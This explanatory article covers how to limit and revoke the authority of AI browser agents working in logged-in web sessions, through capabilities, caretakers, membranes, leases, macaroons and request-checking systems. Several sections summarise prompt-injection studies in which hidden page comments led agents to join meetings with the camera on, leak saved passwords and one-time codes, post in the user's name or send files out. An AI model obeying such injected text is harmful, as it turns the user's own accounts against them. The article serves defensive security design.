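# Revocable authority for AI agents acting in web sessions

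## What authority does an AI agent have in a logged-in browser?

A browser agent working in an account where the user has already signed in can usually do whatever the user can do there. In such an agent, a language model reads web pages and chooses clicks, typing and navigation, which other software then carries out. People ask these agents to search, shop, fill in forms and copy data between websites, and much of that work takes place in signed-in accounts. Browser agents have renewed interest in revocable authority, which is permission to act that its giver can withdraw while the holder is still using it. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1970s, when shared machines ran programs for many people at once.

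A program's authority is the set of effects it can cause, whether or not anyone meant it to have that ability, and is separate from what the program is allowed to do. In the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools available to an agent, which show what it can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it may do with them. In a logged-in browser, an agent can usually do much more than it is authorised to do.

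Suppose a shop owner has her webmail and accounting site open in two tabs. She asks an agent to find the March invoice from her stationery supplier in her email and enter it in the accounts. Halfway through, with the invoice open and the form partly filled in, she withdraws her permission. The job is ordinary, but it moves private data from one site to another, and the last click, which the agent has not yet made, would have a lasting effect.

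### From page to click

The agent works in a loop. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) and work by other researchers describe it in much the same way. The user states the task once, at the start, and each turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. Software turns the current page into input for the model. It can extract text from the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of the page's elements, or take a screenshot, or do both.
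2. The software sends this input to the model together with the user's task, and the model returns an action, such as a click on the button labelled "Save".
3. The software carries out the action in the browser.
4. If the action calls for a request to the website, the browser sends one and attaches the user's cookies. The site answers, the page changes, and the loop starts again.

The model never has to handle the cookies. It returns a short instruction, and the user's authority joins the request later, inside the browser.

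HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, retains almost no information from one request to the next, so websites use cookies to connect requests. When the shop owner signs in, the server sends her browser a short string. The browser returns it with later requests within the cookie's scope, which specifies the servers, kinds of connection and length of time for which the cookie applies. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the current specification, gives the example of a sixteen-character "session identifier". The string need not contain anything about the user. According to *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), servers commonly put an otherwise meaningless value in the cookie and use it as a key to look up information about the session. Barth's text was the standard for over a decade, and the IESG, the steering group of the internet's standards body, approved its successor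 in *Protocol Action* (2025). A session is the browser state, chiefly cookies, that a website uses to recognise requests as coming from a logged-in user.

This kind of authority is ambient, meaning that it applies to every request automatically, without the requester specifying which right it is using. Bingler and colleagues list ambient authority among the security considerations for cookies. A request to open one email carries the same cookie as a request to delete the whole mailbox, whether the owner or the agent makes it. Some sites ask for the password again, or for a one-time code, before a payment or a change of settings. This limits what the agent can do, but less so when the agent can also open the mailbox that receives the code. Hossen cites a disclosure that the agent in an agentic browser already on the market followed instructions in a web page comment, read a one-time password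 from the user's mailbox and posted it publicly.

Browsers have long kept sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one origin from reading the pages of another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host and port. A malicious advertisement therefore cannot run a script that reads the shop owner's mail in the next tab. The agent can move content between origins without breaking this policy, because its software reads the mail page as text, passes the text to the model, and carries out the model's next action on the accounting site. Hossen describes the agent as itself a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates. A designer cannot simply close the channel, because the invoice job requires moving a number from one site to the other.

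### Which agents inherit the session

How much authority an agent starts with depends on where it runs. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of agent. An extension-based agent is an add-on in the browser its user already has open. It can reach the open tabs and active sessions and, if the user allows it, local files. It also inherits permissions the user has already given to particular sites. For example, if she has let a video-meeting site use her camera, an agent in her browser can join a meeting there with the camera on.

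A local clean-browser agent opens a fresh browser on the user's computer. This browser has none of the user's cookies or saved passwords, but the agent can still access local files. A remote isolated agent runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) on another machine and starts with no access to the user's browser or files.

This clean start lasts only until the user signs in. Neither kind of isolated agent could do the invoice job without access to the mailbox and the accounts, and some remote agents, including OpenAI's Operator, can keep login details between sessions. Isolation still helps considerably by keeping the agent out of accounts the job doesn't need, such as the owner's bank and social media, but the agent has as much authority as before within the two accounts it does need.

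### Instructions that the user did not write

An agent's wide authority is a bigger problem because people other than the user can direct how it is used. They can do this through prompt injection, which is text in a page, message or file that a model treats as an instruction although its user did not write it. Prompt injection works because the model receives the task and the page together, as the same kind of input, and models do not reliably distinguish the two. An attacker can put the text in a comment under an article, or in an email to the shop owner, which anybody can send, without exploiting a flaw in the browser's code.

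Shapira and colleagues built a travel website called City-Explorer, posted comments on it as an attacker would, and gave agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. The comments posed as help with the task instead of telling the agent to ignore its instructions, which the researchers call task-aligned injection. One comment promised a more complete summary if the agent joined a meeting. Do Browser, which runs as an extension in the user's browser, joined with the camera and microphone on. In other trials it unmasked a Facebook password that the browser had filled in and sent it to the attacker's server, and published a false confession of theft on the user's Twitter account. Browser Use opens a clean browser, so it had no logged-in sessions to misuse, but it sent a file from the user's computer to an outside server. OpenAI's Operator was more resistant. It posted an embarrassing comment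 in the user's name after the user had asked it to handle the job "end-to-end", but the researchers found it much harder to make it post without asking first when the request left out that phrase.

The study reports success rates of 80 to 100 per cent across several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models are now generations old, and the researchers ran the website themselves, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the same comments would work on a current agent. Shapira and colleagues also list what each of nine kinds of attack requires, and that list is less dated. Posting as the user and extracting private data such as messages both require an active session or stored credentials. Stealing login details requires a browser that fills in saved passwords, or an active session in which the agent can start a password reset. Stealing a file requires access to the file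 system, and using the camera or microphone requires permission granted earlier. In these five attacks, the injected text only directs authority that the agent already has. The other four need only a page that the agent reads, and they make it abandon the task, repeat an action endlessly, visit another site or return a false summary.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew about the underlying fault, the confused deputy problem, long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target that another party has chosen. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short account of an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

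Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the operating system gave the compiler a right called "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. Because the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

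Each part of the story has a counterpart in a logged-in browser.

| Hardy's incident | A browser agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The right to write in SYSX, which the compiler needed for its statistics | The user's session, which the agent needs for the user's task |
| The user who typed a file name | The author of text on a page that the agent reads |
| The name of the billing file | The link, button, recipient or address that the text points to |
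| The operating system, which checked only the compiler's right | The website, which checks only that the session is valid |
| The lost billing records | A forwarded mailbox, or a payment to a stranger |

The match is close but imperfect. Tymshare's user was entitled to run the compiler and name a file, whereas the author of a web page has no right to direct the agent. Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code prescribed, and its programmers could have kept the two sources of authority apart if the system had given them a way to express the difference. Giving a language model a way to express that difference would not guarantee that it kept them apart, because a page can change what the model tries to do.

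The obvious repairs Hardy considers fail for reasons that also apply to browsers. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's directory, since people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A list of forbidden names would have needed revision whenever someone put a new sensitive file in SYSX. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it.

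The web already has other examples of confused deputies. In cross-site request forgery, one site causes the browser to send a request to another, and the browser attaches the user's cookies even though the user didn't make the request. Websites defend themselves by checking that the request came from their own form. Hossen points out that this check doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent opens the real form and submits it as the user would. He finds clickjacking more similar, in which a disguised page tricks a person into pressing a real button on a real site. The usual defence against clickjacking stops other sites from embedding the page, so it doesn't affect an agent that opens the page directly.

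### What the invoice job needs

If page text can redirect whatever authority an agent has, one response is to give the agent less. Saltzer and Schroeder call this least privilege in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they write that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main benefit is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. For an agent, the principle also has to cover time, so that the authority lasts no longer than the task.

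For the shop owner, the difference between the full session and the needs of the job looks like this.

| | What the full session allows | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | Every message and attachment, including password-reset links | A search for the supplier's messages, and the one with the March invoice |
| Changing mail | Sending, forwarding, deleting, setting up automatic forwarding | Nothing |
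| Reading the accounts | Customers, bank details, payroll, an export of the whole ledger | The supplier's record and the blank invoice form |
| Changing the accounts | Altering or deleting any entry, approving payments, adding users | One new entry, for this supplier and this invoice |
| Other signed-in sites | Anything the owner can do there | Nothing |
| Duration | Until the session expires or the owner signs out | Until the entry is saved or she withdraws permission |

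The right-hand column is easier to fill in after the task than before it. The agent has to search for the message containing the invoice, so the user cannot limit its permission to that message in advance. If the supplier sent a link to its own billing site instead of an attachment, the agent also needs access to a third website. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty with agents, because the plan is incomplete when the user hands over authority and two plans for the same goal can require different permissions. Shapira and colleagues recommend least privilege against six of their nine attacks, but warn that overly tight limits will block legitimate steps and loose ones may let the attack through.

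### A check outside the model

Something has to enforce the right-hand column. The standard approach is a reference monitor, a component that allows or refuses each protected action. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, is the source of this idea. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some legitimate user would write hostile programs. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. He applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. It suspended the machine's memory checks while it worked on a user's behalf, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to test completely. A modern browser is larger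 still, which is a reason to put the check in a small, separate component.

The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is called complete mediation. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This is hard to achieve on the web because one click can have several effects. If the accounting site automatically schedules a payment for each new invoice, a monitor that allows the click on "Save" without examining its effects also allows a payment.

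For a browser agent, the monitor has to be outside the model. The model can request any action, but separate software first checks the request against a grant, which is a recorded permission for an agent to produce certain effects under stated conditions. Suppose a hidden line in the supplier's email leads the model to return a click on "Forward" that would send the owner's mail to a stranger. If the grant covers reading mail and excludes sending it, the software blocks the click regardless of what the email says. A sentence in the agent's prompt that forbids forwarding is weaker protection, because the same model reads the email, and the sentence works only as long as the model gives it more weight than the email.

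Placing a constraint in software outside the agent is not enough on its own. One such constraint that Shapira and colleagues include is a classifier that scans pages for embedded instructions, and they concede that an attacker can get past it by rewording the instructions. The classifier is separate from the agent's model, but its verdict still depends on how a program interprets the attacker's words. A monitor that compares the requested action with a grant avoids this problem, provided that the attacker's text did not influence the grant.

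The monitor must also identify who made each request. Anderson assumed that the system had positively identified every user. That assumption fails in a shared session, because the agent's requests carry the owner's cookie and the accounting site attributes them to her. This also makes it difficult to withdraw the agent's access. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines revoking as taking access away from a principal, an entity to which the system grants authorisations. Here the accounting site has only one principal, the shop owner. The agent has no entry of its own for her to remove, and signing out would end her own access too.

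When the shop owner changes her mind, the text of the invoice has already gone to the model and the form is half full. Both sessions are still valid, and the agent may click "Save" on the next turn of the loop. A check made when the agent opened the form would be out of date by then. *Basic Principles* warns that a system that remembers the result of an earlier check must update it whenever authority changes. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that the timing of revocation involves a choice. When an owner revokes access to a file in use, letting the other party finish may be unacceptable to the owner, but cutting off access immediately can severely disrupt the work. For the shop owner, letting the agent finish risks an entry that she no longer wants, and stopping it immediately may leave half an invoice in her accounts.

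## What is a capability, and how can it be taken back?

The shop owner cannot take away her agent's access without losing her own, because the agent uses hers. A capability, the kind of unforgeable reference that Hardy recommended, would give the agent separate access. A program that holds one capability, for one folder of mail, can read that folder and do nothing else. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT, who were working on computers that ran many people's programs at once.

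In the 1966 design, the operating system kept a list of capabilities, or C-list, for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a stretch of memory, and recorded whether the computation could execute, read or write it. A program could refer to an entry only by its position in the list, say number 4, and the operating system looked up the rest. A number that matched no entry was useless. The program could also pass an entry to another program it had started, with the same rights or fewer.

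The same arrangement suits a language model. The model can return "read item 4" while software outside it holds the real reference, so no page can trick the model into revealing a secret it never received. In *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a draft from a Decentralized Identity Foundation working group, Zagidulin and Caballero (2026) likewise want a component more predictable than the agent to hold its cryptographic keys, because a clever prompt may extract a credential from the agent.

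### Lists of users and lists of rights

Most systems control access with an access control list (ACL), which records who may use each resource and how. ACLs and capabilities seem to be two ways of storing the same table. For the invoice job, part of that table might look like this:

| | Supplier's messages | Rest of the mailbox | New invoice form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | read, delete | read, delete | fill in, save |
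| Agent | read | nothing | fill in, save |

Each column is an ACL, and each row is a C-list. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that the two are equivalent only while the table does not change. An ACL has to name its users, so somebody must keep the names up to date. That is hard when programs constantly start and stop, and in practice ACL systems name user accounts and treat every program a person runs as that person. Miller and colleagues knew of no ACL system that treated each running process as a separate subject. Agents make this harder because some exist for only seconds, and Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that giving each one an account does not scale.

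The other difference is in how a program refers to a resource. Under an ACL, it uses a name that carries no right, such as a file name, and the system decides whether to allow access by checking who made the request. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the copying program receives two strings. The user could have typed the name of any file she owns, so the program needs access to all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. On an ordinary Unix machine, `cat` still runs with all of the user's rights, but it could do this job with access to only those two files. A browser agent in a logged-in session works like `cp` because it picks links and addresses by name, and the session supplies the authority for whatever it picks.

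### Four ways to obtain a reference

The object-capability model, the strictest form of the idea, treats every program and resource as an object. One object can affect another only by sending a message through a reference it holds. An object can obtain a reference in four ways.

1. By initial conditions: the reference exists when the system starts. The shop owner's control software might begin with references to her mailbox and her accounts.
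2. By parenthood: an object that creates another receives the only reference to it. If the control software creates a filter for the supplier's messages, nothing else can reach the filter yet.
3. By endowment: the creator gives the new object some of its own references. The control software could start the agent with a reference to the filter and none to the mailbox.
4. By introduction: an object that holds references to two others sends one of them a reference to the other. Once the agent has found the invoice, the control software could send it a reference to a blank invoice form.

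Miller and Shapiro sum up the result as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references leads from the agent to the payroll, the agent will never reach it, whatever the model outputs. A designer can therefore work out an upper limit on the agent's authority by tracing references, without predicting the model's behaviour.

This reasoning fails if there is any other way to get access. Miller and Shapiro exclude C++ from the model because a C++ program can turn a number into a pointer. They exclude Java because its objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other. The reasoning also fails for an ordinary browser because the session's authority is ambient, so any program that can enter a web address can use it.

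### Where capabilities prevent the confused deputy's mistake

Hardy's user needed only the name of the billing file to make the compiler overwrite it. With capabilities, he would have to give the compiler a reference to the output file. He has no reference to the billing file, so he could not make the compiler overwrite it. Miller and colleagues conclude that where a resource's name cannot be separated from the right to use it, nobody can misdirect a deputy by naming a resource they have no right to use.

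Their claim covers only that kind of confusion. A program that holds several references can still use the wrong one, which Miller and colleagues compare to a person at a locked door trying every key on the ring. The program has to keep track of what each reference is for. Hardy's programmers could have written that into the compiler, but a browser agent relies on a model to choose the reference, and the web page influences that model.

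Suppose the agent holds two references, one for reading the supplier's messages and one for filling in a single invoice. It has no reference that can forward mail, so a hidden instruction to do that fails even if the model obeys. But a hidden line can give a false bank account number for the supplier. An account number is only data, which anyone can write, and the agent can copy it into the form through a reference it is supposed to have. Capabilities stop the attacker from choosing a new target, but the attacker can still influence what the agent does with the targets it has.

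A careless grant can also bring the old problem back. "Open any address in this browser" is formally a capability, but it accepts an address from any source and opens it with the user's session, just as `cp` accepts any file name and acts on it with the user's permissions.

### Can a capability be revoked?

For decades, many researchers believed that a capability could not be taken back. Miller and colleagues quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, who wrote that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The belief has a sound basis, because once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the resource's creator, and the program needs nothing more to gain access. The owner of a file with an ACL, by contrast, can revoke access by deleting a line from the list.

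Redell (1974) had already worked through the difficulty in detail in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*. Suppose program A gives program B a capability for an object and later trusts B less. Sending B a weaker capability doesn't help, because B can keep the original. If A controls B, it could search B's memory and delete the capability. The 1966 design had an instruction that let a program erase entries from the C-list of a program it had set up. But B may move its copies around during the search, and may already have passed some to programs that A does not control.

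Redell also considered marking a capability as uncopyable. B could then not pass it to its own helper programs, which he thought made such capabilities nearly useless. Zagidulin and Caballero object to similar bans for agents because an agent that may not share its access can still relay requests for someone else, so the ban only hides the sharing.

Searching the whole machine would require suspending all other work, and A still could not determine which copies to delete. If program D received one capability for X from B and another from C, withdrawing B's access should revoke the first but not the second. A list of programs that have lost access cannot distinguish between D's two capabilities.

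Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can revoke the capability itself, but reply that whoever gave it can make it useless. In their example, a program called Alice wants to let a second program, Bob, use a third, Carol, for a while. Alice creates an intermediary that forwards messages to Carol, gives Bob a reference to the intermediary, and keeps the ability to turn it off. When she turns it off, Bob still has his reference, but it no longer leads to Carol. If Bob has shared it with a fourth program, Ted, then Ted loses access at the same moment, because Bob could only share his reference to the intermediary.

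Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for the direct references that a program holds and "authority" for the effects it can cause, directly or through other programs. The impossibility arguments were based only on permissions. Bob never had permission to use Carol, so by that measure Alice had nothing to revoke, yet she ended his authority over Carol completely.

Working systems also contradict the claim that capability systems cannot withdraw access. Miller and colleagues report that CAP-III implemented revocation by indirection, and that KeyKOS and EROS reduced the overhead by storing where each chain of intermediaries led. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* lists revocation among the well-known protection problems that Hydra's mechanisms address.

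Revoking access through an intermediary still requires Alice to plan ahead. If she gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, a switch she builds later will not affect it. Intermediaries also make audits harder. Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised object, but Miller and Shapiro point out that the list would omit Bob, who has access only through the intermediary. A shop owner who wants to know which agents can read her mail would need a record of every intermediary and who holds it.

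### The caretaker

Programmers call such an intermediary a caretaker. The one below lets an agent search messages from one sender and lets the owner revoke that access.

```
function make_reader(mailbox, sender):
    target = mailbox
    function search(words):
        if target is null: refuse "access withdrawn"
        found = target.find(words, from = sender)
        return a copy of the text of each message in found
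    function revoke():
        target = null
    return search, revoke
```

The owner's control software calls `make_reader` with her mailbox and the stationery supplier's address, then gives `search` to the agent and keeps `revoke`. The two functions share the variable `target`, which nothing else can access. While `target` points to the mailbox, the agent can search for "March invoice" and read the results. After `revoke` runs, every new call to `search` fails, including calls from any helper that received `search` from the agent.

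This caretaker also attenuates: it makes a weaker capability from a stronger one. The mailbox can send and delete mail, but the agent gets no function for doing either, and the filter on `sender` excludes mail from other senders. The filter depends on the mail system's check of who sent each message, because the person writing an email supplies the address on its "From" line.

Miller and Shapiro credit the caretaker pattern to Redell, though his thesis describes it as a standard "escape hatch" that most protection systems already had. He was dissatisfied with caretakers because each access required an extra call to another program, which could take far more work than the access itself, and because the recipient had to use a caretaker differently from the object behind it. Miller and Shapiro avoid the second problem with a general caretaker that forwards any message, so the recipient can use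 it like the original object.

Redell preferred to have the operating system do the forwarding. In one scheme that he examined, the giver stores the real capability in a small piece of memory called a link segment, and gives the recipient an indirect capability that points to the link. The system follows the pointer whenever the recipient uses it, but never lets the recipient copy what the link contains. A recipient who wants to share access can add another link, and so on down a chain. The rights at the end are those that every link allows:

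R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Here R₁ is the set of rights stored in the first link, R₂ the set in the second, and so on. If the owner's link allows reading and searching and the agent's link for its helper allows only reading, the helper can only read. If anyone empties their own link, R becomes empty for everyone further along that chain. Other chains still work, so program D would lose the access it got through B but keep the access it got through C.

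In this scheme, a programmer could accidentally create a circular chain, which the system would follow forever, and long chains were slow to follow. Redell concluded that revocation should be part of the basic capability system, and the rest of his thesis proposes a design for that.

### The membrane

A caretaker controls only one reference. Miller and Shapiro warn in a footnote that their simple version works only if the object behind it does not hand out direct access to itself. The `search` function above avoids this problem by returning copies of text. If it returned message objects instead, each might have a "reply" function or a link to its folder, and the agent could keep using them after the owner called `revoke`.

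A membrane closes this gap by wrapping everything that the agent obtains through the first reference. It needs only a few more lines.

```
function wrap(object, switch):
    if object is plain data: return object
    return a forwarder that, for each request:
        if switch is off: refuse "access withdrawn"
        answer = object.handle(request)
        return wrap(answer, switch)
```

The agent starts with a wrapped mailbox. When it requests a message, the message comes back wrapped, and so does the attachment it requests from that message. Every wrapper checks the same switch, so the owner can turn off that switch to block access to the mailbox, the message and the attachment at once, without needing to know what the agent has collected.

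A complete membrane also wraps references that travel the other way. Suppose the agent gives the mailbox a function to call when new mail arrives. Unless the membrane wraps that function too, the mailbox could use it to pass the agent a direct reference to the new message. When the agent sends a wrapped message back, for instance to have it marked as read, the membrane has to remove the wrapper so that the mailbox recognises its own object.

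Letting plain data through a membrane is a weak point on the web, where text can itself give access. A password-reset link and an invoice link with a secret code in its address are both strings, so the membrane would let them through. Miller and colleagues discuss systems in which every capability is a string of bits like these. They accept that an old proof against capabilities holds wherever a system cannot tell transferring data from transferring a capability. A membrane for web mail would have to find such links and replace them with wrapped references, and it might miss some.

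### Epoch numbers, leases and macaroons

Some techniques revoke access by making a reference go out of date instead of placing an intermediary in front of the resource. Redell mentions an early form in which the owner of an object changes its internal identifier. Existing capabilities contain the old identifier, so they stop working, and the owner receives a new capability. This is quick, but it cuts off everyone else at once.

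An epoch number gives the same effect without renaming the object. The system stores a counter beside the resource and copies its current value into each handle it issues. Each time a handle is used, the system compares the two numbers. Raising the counter from 7 to 8 invalidates every handle marked 7. If each grant has its own counter, the owner can revoke one holder's access without affecting the others.

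The comparison also protects against reused slots. Redell noticed that when a program empties a storage slot and later puts a different capability there, anyone who still has a pointer to the slot gains access to the new contents. He suggested storing an identifier in both the pointer and the slot and comparing them on each access, though he expected this to be cumbersome. Web pages have the same problem. If an agent holds a handle for "the third button" and the page changes, that handle may now point to a button that does something else. If the handle includes a number that goes up whenever the page changes, the system can reject the old handle instead of pressing the wrong button.

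A lease is a grant that ends at a set time unless the issuer renews it. The issuer withdraws it by not renewing it. With a ten-minute lease, an agent may keep its access for almost ten minutes after the owner changes her mind. A one-minute lease shortens this delay but needs ten times as many renewals, and a brief network failure can then interrupt legitimate work.

The difference between a lease and a switch matters most when the network fails. A caretaker keeps forwarding requests if the owner's message to revoke access cannot reach it, whereas an agent that cannot reach the issuer of its lease loses access when the lease expires.

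Macaroons are credentials that work much like cookies but can be attenuated. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced them in *Macaroons* because websites and cloud services still relied on crude ways of sharing access. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, such as "read only" or "before 3 p.m. today". Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a caveat without contacting the server, but cannot remove one.

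According to the abstract of *Macaroons* (2014), the tokens owe their efficiency to a chained HMAC. An HMAC is a short code computed from a message and a secret key, and nobody can feasibly produce it without the key. The server starts with a secret key k and the token's identifier, and each caveat c adds a step:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the last code, sₙ. To add a caveat, the holder uses sₙ as the key for the next step and then discards sₙ. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need sₙ₋₁, which cannot feasibly be worked out from sₙ. The server has k, so it can repeat the whole calculation and check the result. The shop owner's software could take a macaroon for her mailbox, add "messages from the supplier only" and "expires in ten minutes", and give the restricted macaroon to the agent.

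Adding caveats to a macaroon does not revoke anything, because earlier copies still work without the new caveats. The server can reject a macaroon's identifier or discard its key, but this also revokes every macaroon derived from it. A caveat can also require recent proof from another service that the grant still stands, and that service can end access by withholding the proof. Any token that works for whoever presents it can also be used by a thief. Zagidulin and Caballero advise against such tokens for agents because they tend to end up in logs and in the text that a model reads.

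The next table compares the techniques, assuming that the component that checks requests runs a new check each time instead of relying on an earlier answer.

| Technique | Who must be online to withdraw access | How soon it acts | Can one holder lose access alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | The person with the switch, and the caretaker | At the next request | Yes, if each holder has a separate caretaker |
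| Membrane | The person with the switch, and the membrane | At the next request, for everything obtained through it | Yes, if each holder has a separate membrane |
| Epoch number | The person withdrawing access, and the system that stores the counter | At the next request | Only if each grant has its own counter |
| Lease | Nobody, since the issuer just stops renewing | When the current term ends | Yes, if each holder has a separate lease |
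| Macaroon | The server that checks it, or nobody if it is left to expire | At the next request, or at expiry | Only if each holder's macaroon has its own identifier |

In all five, when one holder loses access, everyone else who depends on the same grant loses it too. The owner may want this when an agent has passed its access to a helper, but it can surprise them when two unrelated jobs share one token.

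Zagidulin and Caballero compared seven groups of specifications, including OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act on another, and found a similar imbalance between giving and withdrawing authority. With some of them, a holder can pass on part of its authority offline by signing a new token on its own machine. None of them offers offline revocation, because the withdrawal has to be recorded and has to reach the component that enforces it. Only expiry avoids the need for that communication. It is therefore easy to build a system in which an agent can share its access faster than its owner can withdraw it.

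### What revocation leaves behind

These techniques stop future use of a reference, but they cannot recall information that has already passed through it. Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as "knowledge limited". Once a program has a number, cutting the reference does not remove it. In the invoice job, revocation prevents further searches, but the model keeps the text it has already received, and the company that runs the model may have a copy in its logs.

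Revocation does not undo past actions. If the agent has already saved the invoice, the entry stays in the accounts. Removing it requires authority the agent no longer has, so the owner has to do it herself. Some past actions also continue to have effects. If the grant had allowed changes to the mail settings, the agent could have set up automatic forwarding while it still had access. The mail server would keep forwarding messages after the revocation, because the forwarding rule is stored on the server and does not depend on the agent's reference.

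## How can a browser limit what an agent does in a session?

The caretaker that protected the shop owner's mail controlled access to a mailbox with a search function. A website gives the agent only a page to click and type on, so software enforcing the owner's grant has to work out which part of the page, or which request, corresponds to "read the supplier's messages" or "save one invoice".

Researchers have tried enforcing limits on the agent in three places. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) covers parts of the page before the agent can read them. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent click on anything but checks the requests the browser then sends. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) labels each part of the page by who wrote it, removes what the task does not need and disables controls that fall outside the task. All three systems leave the agent working in the owner's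 signed-in session. None of the researchers tested the invoice job, so the outcomes given for it below follow from their published rules.

### Covering parts of the page

AC4A's permissions apply to resources, such as one day's calendar entries, and not to clicks or web addresses. An application's developer arranges its resources in a tree where each parent contains its children, as a calendar year contains months and a month contains days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, usually read, write or create. Permission to read 2026 covers reading October 2026 but not creating an event there.

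For the invoice job, the owner might grant these three permissions, where the question mark stands for any value:

```
Mailbox(shop)::Sender(stationery supplier)                   read
Accounts(shop)::Supplier(stationery supplier)                read
Accounts(shop)::Supplier(stationery supplier)::Invoice(?)    create
```

AC4A finds missing permissions by subtraction. It starts with everything that an access needs and takes away what each current permission covers:

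M₀ = need

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the permissions the owner currently grants for the action, and Mᵢ is the part of the agent's need that the first i permissions don't cover. AC4A allows the access only if nothing remains uncovered after the last permission. It repeats the calculation for each action, so permission to read never counts towards permission to create. If the agent needs a calendar for June and July and the owner has granted only June, the owner's dashboard shows July as the remainder so she can decide whether to grant it.

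The application has to supply the subtraction rule because AC4A treats "July" as text with no meaning. For example, a credit card application might let the owner grant either the last five transactions or all those from January. If its developer doesn't want to compute how the two overlap, a cautious rule can report the whole need as unmet. This blocks some legitimate access but doesn't allow any that the owner hasn't granted.

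A web page can contain thousands of elements, so a configuration file lists only the ones that matter. It identifies them with selectors, the patterns web designers use to pick out parts of a page, such as a button containing the word "Save". The file pairs each selector with a resource and an action. The resource can depend on what the page currently displays. In the file for Outlook Calendar, a rule reads the month and year from the button above the calendar, so the grid requires permission for whichever month it displays.

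Before the page reaches the agent, AC4A puts a solid dark box marked with a cross over every listed element that the permissions do not cover. In the owner's webmail, the agent could read the supplier's messages, but boxes would cover everything else, including the "Forward" button. A hidden line in the supplier's email could still cause the model to try to forward the mailbox, but the button it needed would be covered. In the accounts, boxes would cover the payroll and bank details but not the new invoice form.

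AC4A repeats this work whenever the page or the permissions change. If the owner removes permission to read mail, boxes cover the messages already on screen. If she removes permission to create invoices, a box covers the "Save" button. The boxes do not remove invoice text that the model has already received or clear a half-completed form underneath.

Overlapping permissions can make a removal ineffective. If the owner grants permission for October and later for all of 2026, AC4A keeps both, so removing the October permission changes nothing. It warns about redundancy only when she adds the narrower permission second. Sharma and Grossman leave users to manage such overlaps. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent given write access to change one calendar event could later use it to delete another on the same day.

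### Checking the request

Software that checks an agent's clicks has to infer what each click will do. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows an agent to click at screen position (246, 1023). A click there might open an email or delete one, depending on the site, the state of the page and the screen size. Forbidding a particular action doesn't help much either. In an experiment, they blocked an agent from navigating directly to a site, but it could still reach the same page by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

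The HTTP request that results from a click usually has a fixed meaning, because the server has to work out what to do from the request. On GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code, a POST request (the kind that submits data) to the address for a user's SSH keys adds a key that can give whoever holds it access to the account's code, whichever button or script sent the request. ceLLMate therefore intercepts the requests and ignores the clicks. Its prototype is a Chrome extension.

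ceLLMate needs a translation from requests to actions, which Meng and colleagues call an agent sitemap. They expect each website's developers to publish one, much as they already publish files that guide search engines. An entry gives the method, the address pattern and, where necessary, the contents of the request, followed by a name for the action. A policy then allows or denies the named action, or allows it under a condition. For the invoice job, the entries and the policy could look like this:

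| Request that the browser sends | Named action | Policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | SearchMail | Allow |
| Fetch one message | ReadMessage | Allow |
| Submit a message for sending | SendMail | Deny |
| Submit a new invoice | CreateInvoice | Allow once, for the stationery supplier only |
| Submit a payment approval | ApprovePayment | Deny |

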